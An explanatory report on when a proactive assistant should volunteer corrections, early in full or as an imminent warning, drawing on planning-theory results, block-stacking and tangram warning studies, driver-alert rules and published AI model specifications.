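# When an assistant should volunteer information: correcting a person early or warning at the point of failure

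## An assistant that knows the person has the task wrong

Proactive assistance is help that a machine, such as a household robot, a driving aid or a software agent that follows a conversation, offers before anyone requests it. Much of the research concerns assistants that lighten a person's work. A different case arises when the person misunderstands the task and the assistant understands it better. For example, a rescue worker heads for a passage that a collapsed wall now blocks, or a commuter is about to turn onto the usual road, where traffic has stopped. The assistant can help by offering unsolicited information before the person sets out, when the person is about to make a mistake, or at some point in between. The best time is not obvious even in very small examples.

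### Two ovens and a one-way door

*HELP! Providing Proactive Support in the Presence of Knowledge Asymmetry* (Caglar and Sreedharan, 2024) describes one such example. A person in a kitchen, represented as a nine-by-seven grid, wants to switch on either of two ovens, one on the left and one on the right. A wall divides the room, and its door lets people pass only from left to right. The person starts on the left. Oil covers the floor on the way to the right-hand oven. The assistant knows this from sensors throughout the kitchen, but the person doesn't, perhaps because the spill happened after their last visit.

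The assistant has the important fact from the start, but no sign of which oven the person has in mind. Both ovens are about six moves away by the shortest route, and a few steps straight ahead could lead to either. If the person means to use the left oven, the oil makes no difference. After the fourth step, the person has gone through the door, only the right oven remains ahead, and the assistant's failure probability (its estimate of the chance that the person is following a plan that will fail) becomes high. A rule such as "speak once failure is more likely than success" triggers a warning at this point. The warning prevents a fall, because the person stops short of the oil. But they cannot go back through the door and the oil blocks the way forward, so neither oven gets switched on.

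If the assistant had mentioned the oil as the person reached the door, the person would have turned towards the left oven. But at that moment the assistant had little evidence that a mistake was coming. It gets strong evidence a step later, when the person can no longer do much with the information. Caglar and Sreedharan would have the assistant speak at the door anyway, based on a rule that compares the expected cost of silence with the cost of a message.

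In this kitchen, mentioning the oil at the very start seems a good idea, since it takes one sentence. Caglar and Sreedharan object that a person who never meant to go right then has something extra to think about for no benefit, and may come to distrust the assistant and ignore it later. This objection is weak when there is only one spill. It gets stronger when the assistant's understanding differs from the person's in dozens of ways, but the example is too small to show how much stronger.

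### What the person believes and what the assistant knows

Planning researchers have a compact way to write down what someone believes about a task: the starting situation, the goal, and what each action needs and does. This is a task model. In the notation that Caglar and Sreedharan use, it is a tuple

$$M = \langle F, A, I, G \rangle$$

where $F$ is the set of facts that can be true or false, $A$ the set of actions, $I$ the facts that hold at the start and $G$ the facts that must hold at the end. Each action has preconditions (the facts it needs) and effects (the facts it adds or removes). A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from $I$ to $G$.

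The kitchen example has two task models, the person's $M^H$ and the assistant's $M^\alpha$. They agree about the door and about what walking does, but they differ in $I$ because the person's list of starting facts leaves out the oil. In other tasks, the models differ in the actions. *Fix the Mind, Not the Move* (Hiranaka, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a novice cook who tries to boil a raw egg in the microwave. The cook sees the kitchen correctly but is wrong about what microwaving does to a sealed shell. The cook will make the same mistake with a whole potato, whereas not knowing about the oil matters only for that floor on that day.

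Knowledge asymmetry means that the assistant's model of the task is more accurate than the person's. This is an assumption in the mathematics, and the kitchen example doesn't test whether the sensors are right. An assistant with a bad sensor could send someone away from a clean oven.

The point of no return is the last moment when the person can still reach the goal if someone tells them the truth. In the kitchen example, that moment comes while the person is still at the door. Caglar and Sreedharan count any state from which the goal can't be reached as a failure state, so by their definition the person has already failed after going through the door, before touching any oil.

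In many tasks, a person can't recover after acting on a mistaken belief. *Proactive Robotic Assistance via Theory of Mind* (2022), a study of a humanoid robot called Pepper, includes one task where recovery is possible and one where it isn't. In the first, Alice looks for a bowl in the wrong cupboard. If nobody helps, she opens an empty cupboard and loses a minute searching. In the second, Bob wants to tell one colleague a secret and keep it from another, but he wrongly believes that the second colleague is out of earshot or that the door between the rooms is shut. If the robot keeps quiet, that colleague hears the secret and Bob fails at his goal, because no later action can make them forget it.

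### Four moments, and what "early" means

The kitchen gives a timeline with four places on it where the assistant could speak.

| Moment | Where the person is | Kind of message | What it can still achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the start | Has not moved yet | Complete correction, which removes every false belief that could lead to a failing plan | The person uses the left oven |
| Before the point of no return | Has reached the door | Pre-emptive intervention, which comes before a step the person cannot undo, even if failure is not yet likely | The person uses the left oven |
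| Just before the error | Is about to step in the oil | Imminent warning | No fall, but no working oven either |
| After the error | Has slipped | Reactive feedback | The person understands what happened and may avoid a second fall |

The time between these moments varies a great deal. In the kitchen, the point of no return comes well before the error, and a warning just before the error falls short because it comes between the two. For Bob, the error is itself the irreversible step, so a warning just before he speaks would still save everything, if there is time to give it.

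A message takes time to say. *Timing the Message* (Hsu, DeCastro and colleagues, 2025) allows about 0.3 seconds for each spoken word, then adds the delay before the listener reacts. In its example, another car is merging as someone drives on a motorway. "Slow down!" takes well under a second, but a driver who hears only that may brake too hard and be hit from behind. "Ease off the gas, there's a car entering from your right" gives the reason but takes more than three seconds. Putting the instruction first saves some of that time, because the driver can start to respond after four words. To be useful, a message therefore has to begin somewhat before the last moment to act. The difference would be unnoticeable in a kitchen but can make a warning useless on a motorway.

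"Early" and "late" mean different things from one study to the next, which makes results easy to misread. Studies of early feedback often compare an imminent warning, about one second before an error, with reactive feedback just after it. Mokhtar, Doorenbos and colleagues (2026), in *TRAFA*, did this with people who stacked coloured blocks in a set order, and 65% of trials succeeded with the earlier warning, against 15% with the later message. Both messages belong at the far end of the kitchen timeline, beyond the door, so the comparison gives no reason to prefer either of them to a conversation before the person starts.

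How early a system can speak also depends on what its designers count as an error. Mokhtar and colleagues counted only placing a wrong block. If they had counted reaching for one, the system could have spoken sooner, but it would also have interrupted people who were only handling the pieces while they thought.

In *When Should AI Chime In?*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked people who had just taken part in a group chat when they would have welcomed particular useful facts. Hotel prices, for instance, are a distraction before anyone has mentioned accommodation and no use once the group has chosen a hotel. A typical participant accepted a window of six or seven conversational turns. Language models that had to decide live, without seeing the rest of the chat, spoke before every participant's window had opened in 46.4% of cases and after every window had closed in only 1.0%. A message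 that is merely useful can therefore come too early. The study did not select messages for their ability to prevent a failure, so it doesn't show how early people would accept a warning.

*Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming* (Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues, 2019) is mostly about robots that explain their own plans, but it opens with a man called Mark, whose voice assistant has several pieces of bad news for him one morning. The coffee beans have run out, he has an early meeting and a presentation near lunchtime, and his car is broken. The assistant could tell him everything as he wakes up. The researchers prefer that it mention the coffee first, the meeting while he drinks it, and the car once he has packed a lunch. Every message arrives before any error, so "late" here means only "later than the beginning". Delaying the news about the car also works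 only if a taxi can still arrive in time once Mark hears it, which is a milder form of the one-way door.

Hiranaka and colleagues tested a system that corrects people between two attempts at the same task. Twenty people played a cooking game without some of its instructions, such as how to open a locked door, then read the system's advice and tried again. The advice responded to the first attempt, so it was late for that attempt but early for the second.

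### A false belief is not yet a failure

An assistant can be certain that a person is wrong about something and have very little idea whether it will matter. In the kitchen the assistant is sure of the false belief from the first second and unsure of the failure until the door. These are separate quantities, and the formal definition of failure probability keeps them apart. Let $O_t$ be the actions the assistant has seen up to time $t$, and let $\Pi_F^H$ be the set of plans that reach the goal in the person's task model and fail in the assistant's. Then the failure probability in Caglar and Sreedharan is

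$$P_F(O_t) = \sum_{\pi \in \Pi_F^H} P(\pi \mid O_t, M^H),$$

the total probability that the person has chosen one of those plans. A false belief matters only through this set. Someone who is wrong about the weather outside has a false belief that adds no failing plans at all, since no route to an oven depends on rain. The oil does add failing plans, but a person heading left is not following any of them.

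The example of Alice's bowl shows that a robot can be certain a person is wrong before it is certain the mistake will affect their task. Alice puts the bowl in one cupboard and leaves, and Bob then moves it to another. Pepper, the robot, now has reason to think Alice is wrong about where the bowl is. But she might come back to make coffee, which doesn't require a bowl. Pepper infers that she is making soup and will open the wrong cupboard only when she returns and takes out a can of soup. It then tells her where the bowl is.

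People also correct some false beliefs without help. In *Robust Planning for Human-Robot Joint Tasks* (Favier, Shekhar and Alami, 2022), a robot and a person cook pasta together. While the person fetches the pasta from the next room, the robot turns on the stove and salts the water. When the person returns, they can see that the stove is on but not that the water is salted, so they may wait indefinitely for the robot to add salt. The robot therefore tells them about the salt but not the stove.

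Across this task and a second one about packing boxes, 87.5% of the starting situations contained some mismatch between the person's beliefs and the truth, but the robot spoke in only about 62% of the plans. The second figure is not simply a subset of the first, because a mismatch can also arise partway through a task, as it does with the salt. And 62% is probably too high as an estimate of how often silence would have caused trouble. Favier and colleagues have the robot speak whenever the false belief changes which actions the person could take or what those actions would do, and they say their system does not check whether the change would harm the task. The people are also simulated and notice everything visible as soon as they walk in, which real cooks sometimes fail to do.

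Even the first kind of certainty is harder to get outside such examples. The oil and the bowl are easy cases because the assistant saw the world change, or at least knows that the person did not see it change. When it has to infer a belief from behaviour, it often guesses wrong. In the cooking game of Hiranaka and colleagues, players reported that an average of 1.90 tips per session were new to them and 1.64 covered something they already knew.

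That leaves three positions on when to speak. The assistant can correct the person fully before the task begins and accept that much of the correction may never matter. It can wait until an error is imminent, when it has the best evidence that the message is necessary. Or it can choose the moment with the least expected harm, which may mean speaking at the door on weak evidence. People who favour different positions can agree about everything in the kitchen and still disagree about real tasks, where they dispute how much early information people absorb and remember, how much an interruption disrupts them, which options a late warning leaves open, and how well an assistant can predict that a person will fail.

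## The case for correcting the person fully before the task begins

The assistant in the kitchen had to guess which oven the person wanted. A complete correction removes the need to guess which plan a person has chosen, because someone who knows about every hazard that could spoil their plans will only consider plans that don't fail.

An early message also interrupts no work, because the person hasn't started, and it arrives while every option is still open. The assistant works out the message once instead of revising it after every step. People are also unlikely to ask about a problem, such as a spill, that they have no reason to suspect. Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2026), in *Position*, call such gaps in knowledge unknown unknowns and argue that an assistant that only answers requests is badly suited to them. They don't recommend that it say everything at once, because raising every possible gap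 can overwhelm people or send them in the wrong direction.

How serious that risk is depends partly on how long a complete correction has to be. Planning researchers have a method for working out that length.

### Task models as lists of facts

The method comes from research on a different problem, how a robot can justify its plan to a puzzled human. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) rewrites the robot's and the person's models of the task as two lists of facts. Each list has an entry for everything that is true at the start, each part of the goal, and each precondition, effect and cost of each action. The disagreement between the robot and the person is the set of entries that appear on only one list.

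An explanation is a set of edits to the person's list, each adding or removing one entry. Model reconciliation is the search for a suitable set. Every edit must agree with the robot's own list, which rules out convenient falsehoods. Falsely telling the person in the kitchen that the right-hand oven is broken would keep them away from the oil, but it wouldn't count as an explanation.

Chakraborti and colleagues illustrate this with Fetch, a robot that may topple over unless it tucks in its arm and lowers its torso before driving. To move a block, Fetch picks it up, tucks its arm (which also lowers the torso), drives and puts the block down. A person who thinks the robot can simply drive off will see the tucking as a wasted step. Telling the person one fact, that driving requires a tucked arm, makes the plan look as good to them as it does to the robot.

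Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation complete when it achieves this. If $\pi^*$ is the robot's plan, $\hat{M}$ the person's model after the edits and $C(\pi, \hat{M})$ the cost of a plan $\pi$ in that model, the condition is

$$C(\pi^*, \hat{M}) = \min_{\pi} C(\pi, \hat{M}).$$

An explanation is complete, in the narrow sense used here, if it makes one given plan look optimal. A minimally complete explanation is the smallest set of edits that does this.

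Such an explanation can fail when the person learns another true fact. Suppose they learn that Fetch must also lower its torso before driving, but still don't know that tucking does this. The robot's plan now seems to be missing a step. To prevent this, Chakraborti and colleagues define a monotonic explanation as one that no further true fact about the task can undo. For Fetch, it takes two edits: tucking lowers the torso, and driving requires a lowered torso.

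Both kinds of explanation can be much shorter than a list of everything the person has wrong. Chakraborti and colleagues tested them on three standard families of planning problems, using simulated people whose models lacked some of the rules.

| Problem family | All differences | Minimally complete explanation | Monotonic explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlocksWorld (stacking blocks) | 10 | 2 to 3 | 3 to 5 |
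| Rover (exploring a planet) | 10 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 |
| Logistics (delivering packages) | 5 | 4 to 5 | 4 to 5 |

In Logistics, almost none of the corrections could be left out. How much an assistant saves by skipping corrections depends on how many of the person's mistakes affect the plan, and a designer can't assume that most of them won't.

### Justifying one plan or ruling out the bad ones

A person who makes their own plans needs a different kind of message. Imagine a canoeist heading for a campsite downstream. An island splits the river into two channels, and the current is too strong for her to paddle back. Paddling takes two hours either way. She believes both channels are clear, but she is wrong about three things:

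- A fallen tree blocks the left channel.
- Further down the left channel, the water is too high for a canoe to pass under a bridge.
- A closed gate blocks the right channel.

Each obstacle has a landing place before it, where she could get out and spend an hour carrying the canoe round. She knows about the landing places but sees no reason to use them.

An assistant on her phone knows about all three obstacles. The best plan is to go right and carry the canoe once, which takes three hours. To make this plan look best to her, the assistant has to mention the gate, because otherwise the carry seems pointless, and one obstacle on the left, because otherwise that channel still looks like a two-hour trip. A minimally complete explanation therefore needs only two facts. But if the assistant mentions the gate and the tree, both channels seem to take three hours. She may go left, carry the canoe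 round the tree and then run into the bridge.

A minimal correction has to prevent that too, so at this point it needs all three facts. Caglar and Sreedharan use the same lists and edits as Chakraborti and colleagues but change the test to require that the failure probability be zero after the edits. Any set of true edits that passes this test is a valid correction, and the smallest is the minimal correction.

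A minimal correction can also be shorter than a minimally complete explanation. If the canoeist merely underestimated how long one clear channel takes, an explanation might have to fix that estimate to show that the other channel is better. A minimal correction could leave it out, because the canoeist would still reach the campsite, even if the trip were slow.

### Why an early correction stays valid

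Caglar and Sreedharan prove that a correction that is valid now stays valid whatever the person does next. Any plan the person can still follow after a few more steps was already available at the time of the correction, which ruled out the plans that fail. If the canoeist hears about all three obstacles before the island, she has what she needs in either channel. A correction that is valid later may not have been valid earlier. Once she is in the right channel, a message about the gate alone is valid, but before the island it would have left her free to go left and hit the tree.

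They also prove that the minimal correction never grows as the assistant observes more actions. If $\mathcal{E}_t$ is the minimal correction after $t$ actions and $|\mathcal{E}_t|$ the number of edits in it, then

$$|\mathcal{E}_{t+1}| \leq |\mathcal{E}_t|.$$

This follows from the result about validity. The old message would still work after another action, so the shortest message that works can't be longer than the old one.

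| Where the canoeist is | Obstacles she could still hit | Size of the minimal correction |
|---|---|---|
| Above the island | Tree, bridge, gate | 3 facts |
| Left channel, above the tree | Tree, bridge | 2 facts |
| Left channel, past the tree | Bridge | 1 fact |
| Right channel, above the gate | Gate | 1 fact |

The message gets shorter here only because she can't paddle back. On a lake, she could enter one channel, change her mind and try the other, so the assistant would have to mention all three obstacles for as long as she could still switch. The message about the oil in the kitchen never gets shorter either.

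A valid correction prevents failing plans, but it doesn't guarantee that a successful one remains. After the person in the kitchen has gone through the one-way door, the message about the oil is still valid, but only because it leaves them with no plan at all. Someone who favours speaking early can fairly point out that by then the message has lost most of its value.

The proof also covers only what the person does next, and people learn things along the way. Suppose the canoeist believes the river's third channel is dry, when in fact it is flowing but has a fence across it. A minimal correction can leave out the fence, because she would never plan to go that way. If she then sees the water, she may turn into the channel and hit the fence. Chakraborti and colleagues found a similar problem with Fetch, where a true fact invalidated an explanation that was too short. A complete correction would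 include the fence, which is a good reason to say more than the minimum at the start.

Neither result helps if the river itself changes. If another tree falls after she sets off, the assistant has to speak again.

### Preparing a message early and giving it early

Working out a short correction can take a long time. Caglar and Sreedharan report an average of 278.7 seconds, with a standard deviation of 200.5, which is too long for a canoeist who is about to hit a tree. The time rises steeply with the number of false beliefs. On one BlocksWorld problem, the search that Chakraborti and colleagues used for minimally complete explanations took 18.2 seconds when the two models differed in three facts and 6,849.9 seconds, or almost two hours, when they differed in ten. Newer computers would cut these times, but the search has to consider combinations of facts, and each extra fact can double the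 number of combinations.

This argument only shows that the assistant should prepare a correction before the task begins, not that it should deliver one then. A valid correction stays valid, so the assistant can compute it in advance and deliver it later. Caglar and Sreedharan raise this possibility when they ask whether it is better to prepare a correction that covers everything the person might do and give it once the assistant is confident enough, or to wait until the point of failure and calculate the smallest one. The case for also delivering the correction early has to rest on the fact that doing so keeps options open and avoids the need for a forecast.

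Caglar and Sreedharan then measured how much shorter a message gets if the assistant waits. They used three families of planning problems: Rovers, Elevator (a lift that carries passengers) and Gripper (a robot that carries balls between rooms). They created each simulated person by randomly deleting five preconditions and "delete effects" (the facts that an action makes false) from the correct rules. As the assistant observed more actions, the minimal correction shrank in Rovers and Elevator, with the larger drop in Rovers. In Gripper it stayed the same size in every problem.

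They explain that Gripper has very few rules, so a person who lacks any one of them misunderstands the whole task. It is as if every route open to the canoeist contained every obstacle. Reversibility may also matter. The robot in Gripper can put down anything it picks up and return to any room it leaves, so its earlier actions rarely rule out the plans that would fail.

These measurements only modestly support waiting. The simulated people lacked so few rules that even the longest correction was fairly short, and waiting saved nothing in one of the three families. More importantly, nobody read the messages. Caglar and Sreedharan compared the number of facts in early and late corrections, but a simulation can't show whether people understand two facts better than four, or whether they mind hearing the other two.

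### Do needless facts do harm?

Caglar and Sreedharan object that needless facts burden people and teach them to ignore the assistant. The best reply is that this is the effect of a badly chosen message. A complete correction leaves out the weather and anything else that couldn't cause a failure. For the canoeist, it takes three short sentences. A fact that turns out not to matter is also different from a false alarm. If she hears about all three obstacles and goes right, she finds the gate closed, as the assistant told her, and has no reason to doubt what it told her about the tree. A warning in the middle of the task implies that she is making a mistake, so if she isn't, she knows the assistant was wrong. A needless fact at the start should therefore reduce her trust less than a needless warning later. This is plausible but as untested as the objection, since Caglar and Sreedharan had no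 human participants.

In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, a follow-up to the 2017 work, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) studied how people explain a plan to someone with outdated information. Students played a robot inside a disaster site. For each of 12 routes, they saw the true map and a teammate's outdated one, and had to convince the teammate that the route was correct and the best available by marking changes on the outdated map. The 12 students who were not asked to be brief mostly marked every difference between the maps. Another 10, who were asked to use as little information as possible, mostly gave minimally complete explanations.

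So people's first instinct seems to be to correct everything. But Chakraborti and colleagues suggest this may be because the maps differed in only a few places and the students had no time limit. The students were also defending a route they already had, and their choices show what people like to send, which may not be what they like to receive. Many also added written notes, and they were less confident that the map changes were sufficient than that the changes were necessary.

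The reply to Caglar and Sreedharan gets weaker as the list gets longer. A person can easily remember three obstacles for an hour, but not thirty, and the one that matters may be the twenty-eighth. Experiments that give people explanations whole or in parts are relevant to how quickly this becomes a problem. The number of facts is also only a rough measure of the burden. The survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) describes evidence that users value some explanations more than others even when the theory treats them as equivalent. An explanation that mentions the gate and the tree is as short as one that mentions the gate and the bridge, but a canoeist might find one much easier to picture.

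A more basic difficulty is that a correction can be only as complete as the assistant's own model of the task. Kaur and colleagues point out that a system can be very confident because its model leaves out something important. If the assistant doesn't know about a fourth obstacle, its correction won't mention it, and a canoeist who thinks she has heard about every obstacle may be less watchful than one who has heard about none.

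### What AI developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents describing how they want their AI models to behave, and both documents rely on the model's judgment about what to volunteer. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI's announcement of its October 2026 revision, says that models should understand people's intentions well enough to act sensibly in situations their instructions don't cover. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), quotes the relevant part of the new text, which says the model should consider how a user might respond to relevant information or to consequences they have overlooked. If someone is about to send an angry email they might regret, the model can "surface these considerations and help the user reflect", but the decision remains theirs. The model should do this "when appropriate",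 which permits a warning before the person starts writing as well as one just before they press send.

*Claude's Constitution*, written by Askell and Carlsmith and first published by Anthropic in January 2026, generally favors good judgment over strict rules. It asks Claude models to speak frankly and to treat users as adults who can decide what is good for them. Mowshowitz notes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* that it lists being forthright as an honesty trait. But the constitution also warns that a model that learns always to recommend professional help when someone discusses their emotions, even when this doesn't serve the person, might come to care more about protecting itself than about the person's needs. A well-meant rule that a model must list every possible problem before every task could have the same effect.

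## The case for waiting until an error is imminent

If her assistant speaks above the island, the canoeist needs three facts at once, but if it waits, it can give her one at a time. Suppose she takes the right channel. As she nears the landing place above the gate, her phone tells her that the gate ahead is shut and that she should get out here. She can act on this immediately, with nothing to remember, and she never hears about the tree or the bridge. If she had gone left, she would have heard two such messages and spent an extra hour carrying the canoe, but she would still have reached the campsite.

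If an assistant waits until an error is imminent, most of its messages could be short, about what the person is doing at that moment, and given only to people who need them. The person's own actions show which correction matters, so it can't get lost among others.

Research on training offers some support for waiting. Kester, Kirschner and colleagues (2001), in *Just-in-time information presentation and the acquisition of complex cognitive skills*, borrow an idea from factories that order parts only when they need them. In one of their examples, a trainee has to find faults in a distillery. During the work, they would tell the trainee how to switch off an alarm, so the trainee can use the fact immediately instead of having to remember it and match it to the right step later. But they would explain beforehand how temperature changes affect the distillery, because the trainee needs time to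 connect that to what they already know. By this reasoning, news of an oil spill can wait until the person gets near it, but the novice cook should learn why sealed food bursts in a microwave before starting to cook.

Some errors also can't be prevented by a briefing. A driver who glances away as the car in front brakes saw the road correctly a moment earlier, and nobody could have told them about the braking before they set off. In *Advanced driver assistance*, an overview from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Mueller reports that forward collision warnings alone reduce rear-end crashes by 27%. This is strong evidence for imminent warnings because it comes from real roads and a crash can't be undone. Systems that also brake automatically cut these crashes by half, so a warning often isn't enough. Drivers also have to leave the warning on, and among cars with a lane departure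 warning but no automatic steering correction, only 57% had it active when researchers checked them at dealerships.

### The threshold rule

An assistant that waits needs a way to decide when it has waited long enough. The simplest is a threshold rule, under which the assistant speaks at the first moment $t$ when

$$P_F(O_t) \geq \theta,$$

where $P_F(O_t)$ is the failure probability given the actions so far and $\theta$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. A high threshold means fewer needless warnings, but they come later and the assistant misses more errors. In the kitchen, if both ovens seem equally likely at first, a threshold of 0.4 triggers a message before the person moves. A threshold of 0.9 keeps the assistant silent until the person has gone through the one-way door, which is too late to save the task.

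A threshold rule can produce an early warning even when the threshold is high. The canoeist believes both channels are clear, so every route she is likely to choose will fail, and her probability of failure is close to 1 before she launches. Under the rule, the assistant would speak straight away. To delay the message until she reaches the landing place, the designer has to base the rule on the narrower probability that she will make an error in the next few moments.

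Many real systems can't estimate even that, so their designers set the threshold on something easier to measure. European law now requires one such system in new cars. Under the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/...* (2023), a car travelling at 50 km/h or more must warn a driver who has looked down for 3.5 seconds, for instance at their lap or a central screen. Between 20 and 50 km/h, the limit is 6 seconds. The requirement has covered all newly made cars and vans since 7 July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Every new EU car now needs a camera that watches the driver*.

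The time limits are a proxy for the probability of harm. At 50 km/h a car covers about 49 metres in 3.5 seconds, which is dangerous if something is in the way and harmless if the road is empty. The rule is easy to test and hard to dispute, but it treats both cases alike, so it interrupts some drivers who would have been fine.

### Stacking blocks from memory

TRAFA, the block-stacking system, predicts the error itself. In the study by Mokhtar and colleagues, the 20 participants saw the names of seven colours on a screen for one second, then had to stack seven Duplo blocks in that order from memory.

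A camera above the table records 15 images a second. Software locates the blocks, identifies their colours, follows 42 points on the person's hands and notes which block the person touched last. A small neural network takes the last second of hand movement and the layout of the blocks, and forecasts where the hands will be over the next second. The system gives a warning if two things are true:

- The forecast path enters the area where the person is building the stack.
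- The last block the person touched is not the next one in the sequence.

The warning is a tone followed by a spoken colour, a red screen showing the wrong colour and the right one, or both. Mokhtar and colleagues chose to forecast one second ahead because people take 0.2 to 0.3 seconds to respond to something they see, and forecasts further ahead are less reliable.

It is fairly easy to predict which block someone will place. In test recordings, 99.1% of the system's predictions were right, and it correctly anticipated 86.9% of placements. A much simpler rule, which assumes that people will place whatever they touch, scored 96.0% and 78.7%.

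Each participant did the task twice without feedback and twice with each type of warning both before and after errors. The table averages over the types of warning.

| | No feedback | Feedback after the error | Warning before the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials with no wrong placement | 12.5% | 15.0% | 65.0% |
| Changes needed to correct the sequence | 2.70 | 2.06 | 0.74 |
| Messages per trial | None | 2.3 | 2.5 |
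| Correct blocks per minute | 7.3 | 7.7 | 8.7 |
| Time per trial | 33.1 s | 47.1 s | 46.9 s |

The success rates exaggerate the advantage of the earlier warning. Mokhtar and colleagues counted a trial as a failure if it contained any wrong placement, even one that the person then corrected, so feedback after an error could not make the trial a success. The number of changes needed to correct the sequence is a fairer measure, because feedback on one error can still prevent the next. That number was almost two thirds lower with the earlier warning than with reactive feedback, and it was lower for all 20 participants.

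The earlier warning didn't significantly shorten the task. A wrong block takes little time to remove, and Mokhtar and colleagues noticed that people became more cautious when the system warned them, sometimes pausing to rethink. Trials with either kind of feedback took about 14 seconds longer than trials with none. Even so, 12 participants preferred warnings before errors, 7 preferred feedback afterwards and 1 preferred no feedback.

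### A puzzle with no fixed order

The blocks had only one correct order, so TRAFA could always identify the correct next step. In many tasks, such as assembling furniture, people can do the steps in different orders and try things out as they go. *TanCRAFT* (Mokhtar, Doorenbos and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to tangrams, puzzles in which people arrange seven flat pieces into a shape such as a swan.

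TanCRAFT divides each shape into two parts, such as a head and a body, and knows how many pieces of each type belong in each part. It counts a placement as a mistake only if that part already has all the pieces of that type it needs. If the swan's head needs one small triangle and has one, adding another is a mistake, but turning the first one round is not. The system works in four stages:

1. **Track.** It follows the pieces and the person's hands through an overhead camera, and estimates where a piece is when a hand covers it.
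2. **Reason.** It works out which part of the shape each placed piece belongs to. In tests it was right 95.8% of the time, against 71.0% for a method that relied only on where pieces usually go.
3. **Forecast.** It predicts the path of the moving piece over the next second or so.
4. **Intervene.** It estimates the probability that the piece is going to each part. If the most likely destination has no room for that type of piece, and its probability is at least 0.55, the system gives a warning.

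The system warns the person if it estimates a 0.6 chance that a second small triangle is heading for the swan's head, but stays silent if it estimates 0.5.

Mokhtar and colleagues tested these forecasts on recordings of people who had received no warnings before their mistakes. In the recordings, people moved a piece into a new part of the shape 498 times, and 96 of those moves were mistakes. A forecast counted only if it came at least 0.44 seconds before the mistake. The system anticipated 77% of the mistakes (its recall), and 45% of its warnings were right (its precision). It would therefore have caught about 74 of the 96 mistakes and given roughly 90 false alarms.

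That is a good result for a hard problem, since only 19% of the moves were mistakes and a warning more than doubled the odds that one was coming. A version of TRAFA adapted to the same puzzles had a similar recall of 0.79, but its precision was only 0.25, so it gave about 230 false alarms.

TanCRAFT's false alarms weaken the claim that late warnings leave people alone unless they are about to err. Even a second before the event, more than half of its warnings would have gone to people who were not making a mistake, and false alarms can teach people to ignore an assistant. That is a lower success rate than one might expect from a system that gives a warning only when it is at least 55% confident. A likely reason is that the system checks more than nine times a second, so a piece that merely passes near the wrong part has several chances to set off a warning.

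Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more mistakes. Mokhtar and colleagues chose 0.55 before making these recordings. Of the thresholds they later compared, 0.55 had the highest F1 score, which weights precision and recall equally. Equal weighting is a reasonable default for a puzzle, but someone designing a warning for surgeons may care much more about one than the other.

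The recordings came from the no-feedback and reactive-feedback sessions of a study with 20 participants. Each participant solved four puzzles, one in each feedback condition, with up to four minutes per puzzle. In the fourth condition, a continuous tone replaced the single warning and grew louder with the system's confidence that a mistake was coming.

| | No feedback | Feedback after the mistake | Warning before the mistake | Continuous tone |
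|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes per puzzle | 4.90 | 1.95 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Puzzles solved | 45% | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| Average time | 193.8 s | 172.9 s | 148.5 s | 170.1 s |
| Reported workload (lower is easier) | 3.63 | 3.20 | 3.05 | 3.32 |
| Messages per puzzle | None | 1.20 | 2.75 | 1.85 |

Most of the reduction in mistakes came from having feedback at all. Reactive feedback prevented about three mistakes per puzzle, presumably because people learned from the first one, and giving the message earlier prevented about one more. Earlier feedback also required roughly one and a half extra messages per puzzle, which seems worthwhile if a mistake is serious but not if the person can simply slide the piece back.

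The evidence for that last step is also weaker than the averages suggest. Mokhtar and colleagues found that the earlier warning led to significantly fewer mistakes than reactive feedback (p = 0.036), but they used one-sided tests, which can detect a difference only in the direction they expected. A two-sided test would roughly double the p-value, putting it above the usual limit of 0.05. The significant improvements they report in time, workload and puzzles solved are all relative to no feedback.

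The continuous tone is an alternative that doesn't require the system to choose one moment to give a warning. People can hear the system's uncertainty grow and decide when to react. They made the fewest mistakes with the tone, but they took longer than with single warnings and found the task more demanding. With only 20 people, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

### What the two studies compared

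Neither study had a group that received a thorough briefing and no warnings, so neither can show that a late warning is better than an early correction. In the block task, the obvious early correction would have been to show the colours for longer than a second. If people had been able to learn the sequence, or keep it in view, many probably wouldn't have needed a warning.

The tangram study is a little more favourable to late warnings. A panel that stayed on the screen throughout showed which part of the shape each piece belonged to, yet people without feedback still made almost five mistakes per puzzle. People evidently don't always use the right information when it is nearby, though a panel they can overlook differs from an explanation before they start.

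People in these studies also had no firm false belief to give up. The block stackers had seen the right order and forgotten it, or never managed to read it all. Someone who can't remember whether blue or yellow comes next will readily accept that it is blue. A canoeist who is sure the channel is clear may question a warning on her phone to get out, and the assistant then has to explain about the gate while she drifts towards it. A warning can also stop an action without changing the belief behind it. If someone shouts "Stop!" as the novice cook reaches for the microwave, the egg is safe, but the cook may later make the same mistake with a potato.

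Mistakes in both tasks were easy to undo, so the studies probably understate the value of a well-timed warning. Preventing a wrong cut in surgery matters far more than preventing a wrong block. It also means that neither task had a point of no return before the error. A person warned at the last second could always still finish, which isn't true of the person in the kitchen.

*Must AI Spell It Out?* (Das, Demberg and Feit, 2026), a study of drone monitoring, comes closer to comparing early and late information because it varied both. Its 114 participants watched 24 changing numbers for about 17 seconds at a time and had to click on any that reached a dangerous level. A briefing before each scene covered either 75% or 30% of the problems to come. During the scene, half the participants had an assistant that described problems in full, in the order they arose, until it ran out of speaking time.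 The others had an assistant that took account of the briefing, giving shorter alerts for problems the person could identify unaided and using the time saved for the rest.

With the plain assistant, people caught 82.4% of problems after the fuller briefing and 74.5% after the shorter one. With the adaptive assistant, they caught 85.7% and 86.0% respectively, so the fuller briefing made no difference. This is the best evidence here that good messages during a task can make up for a shorter briefing.

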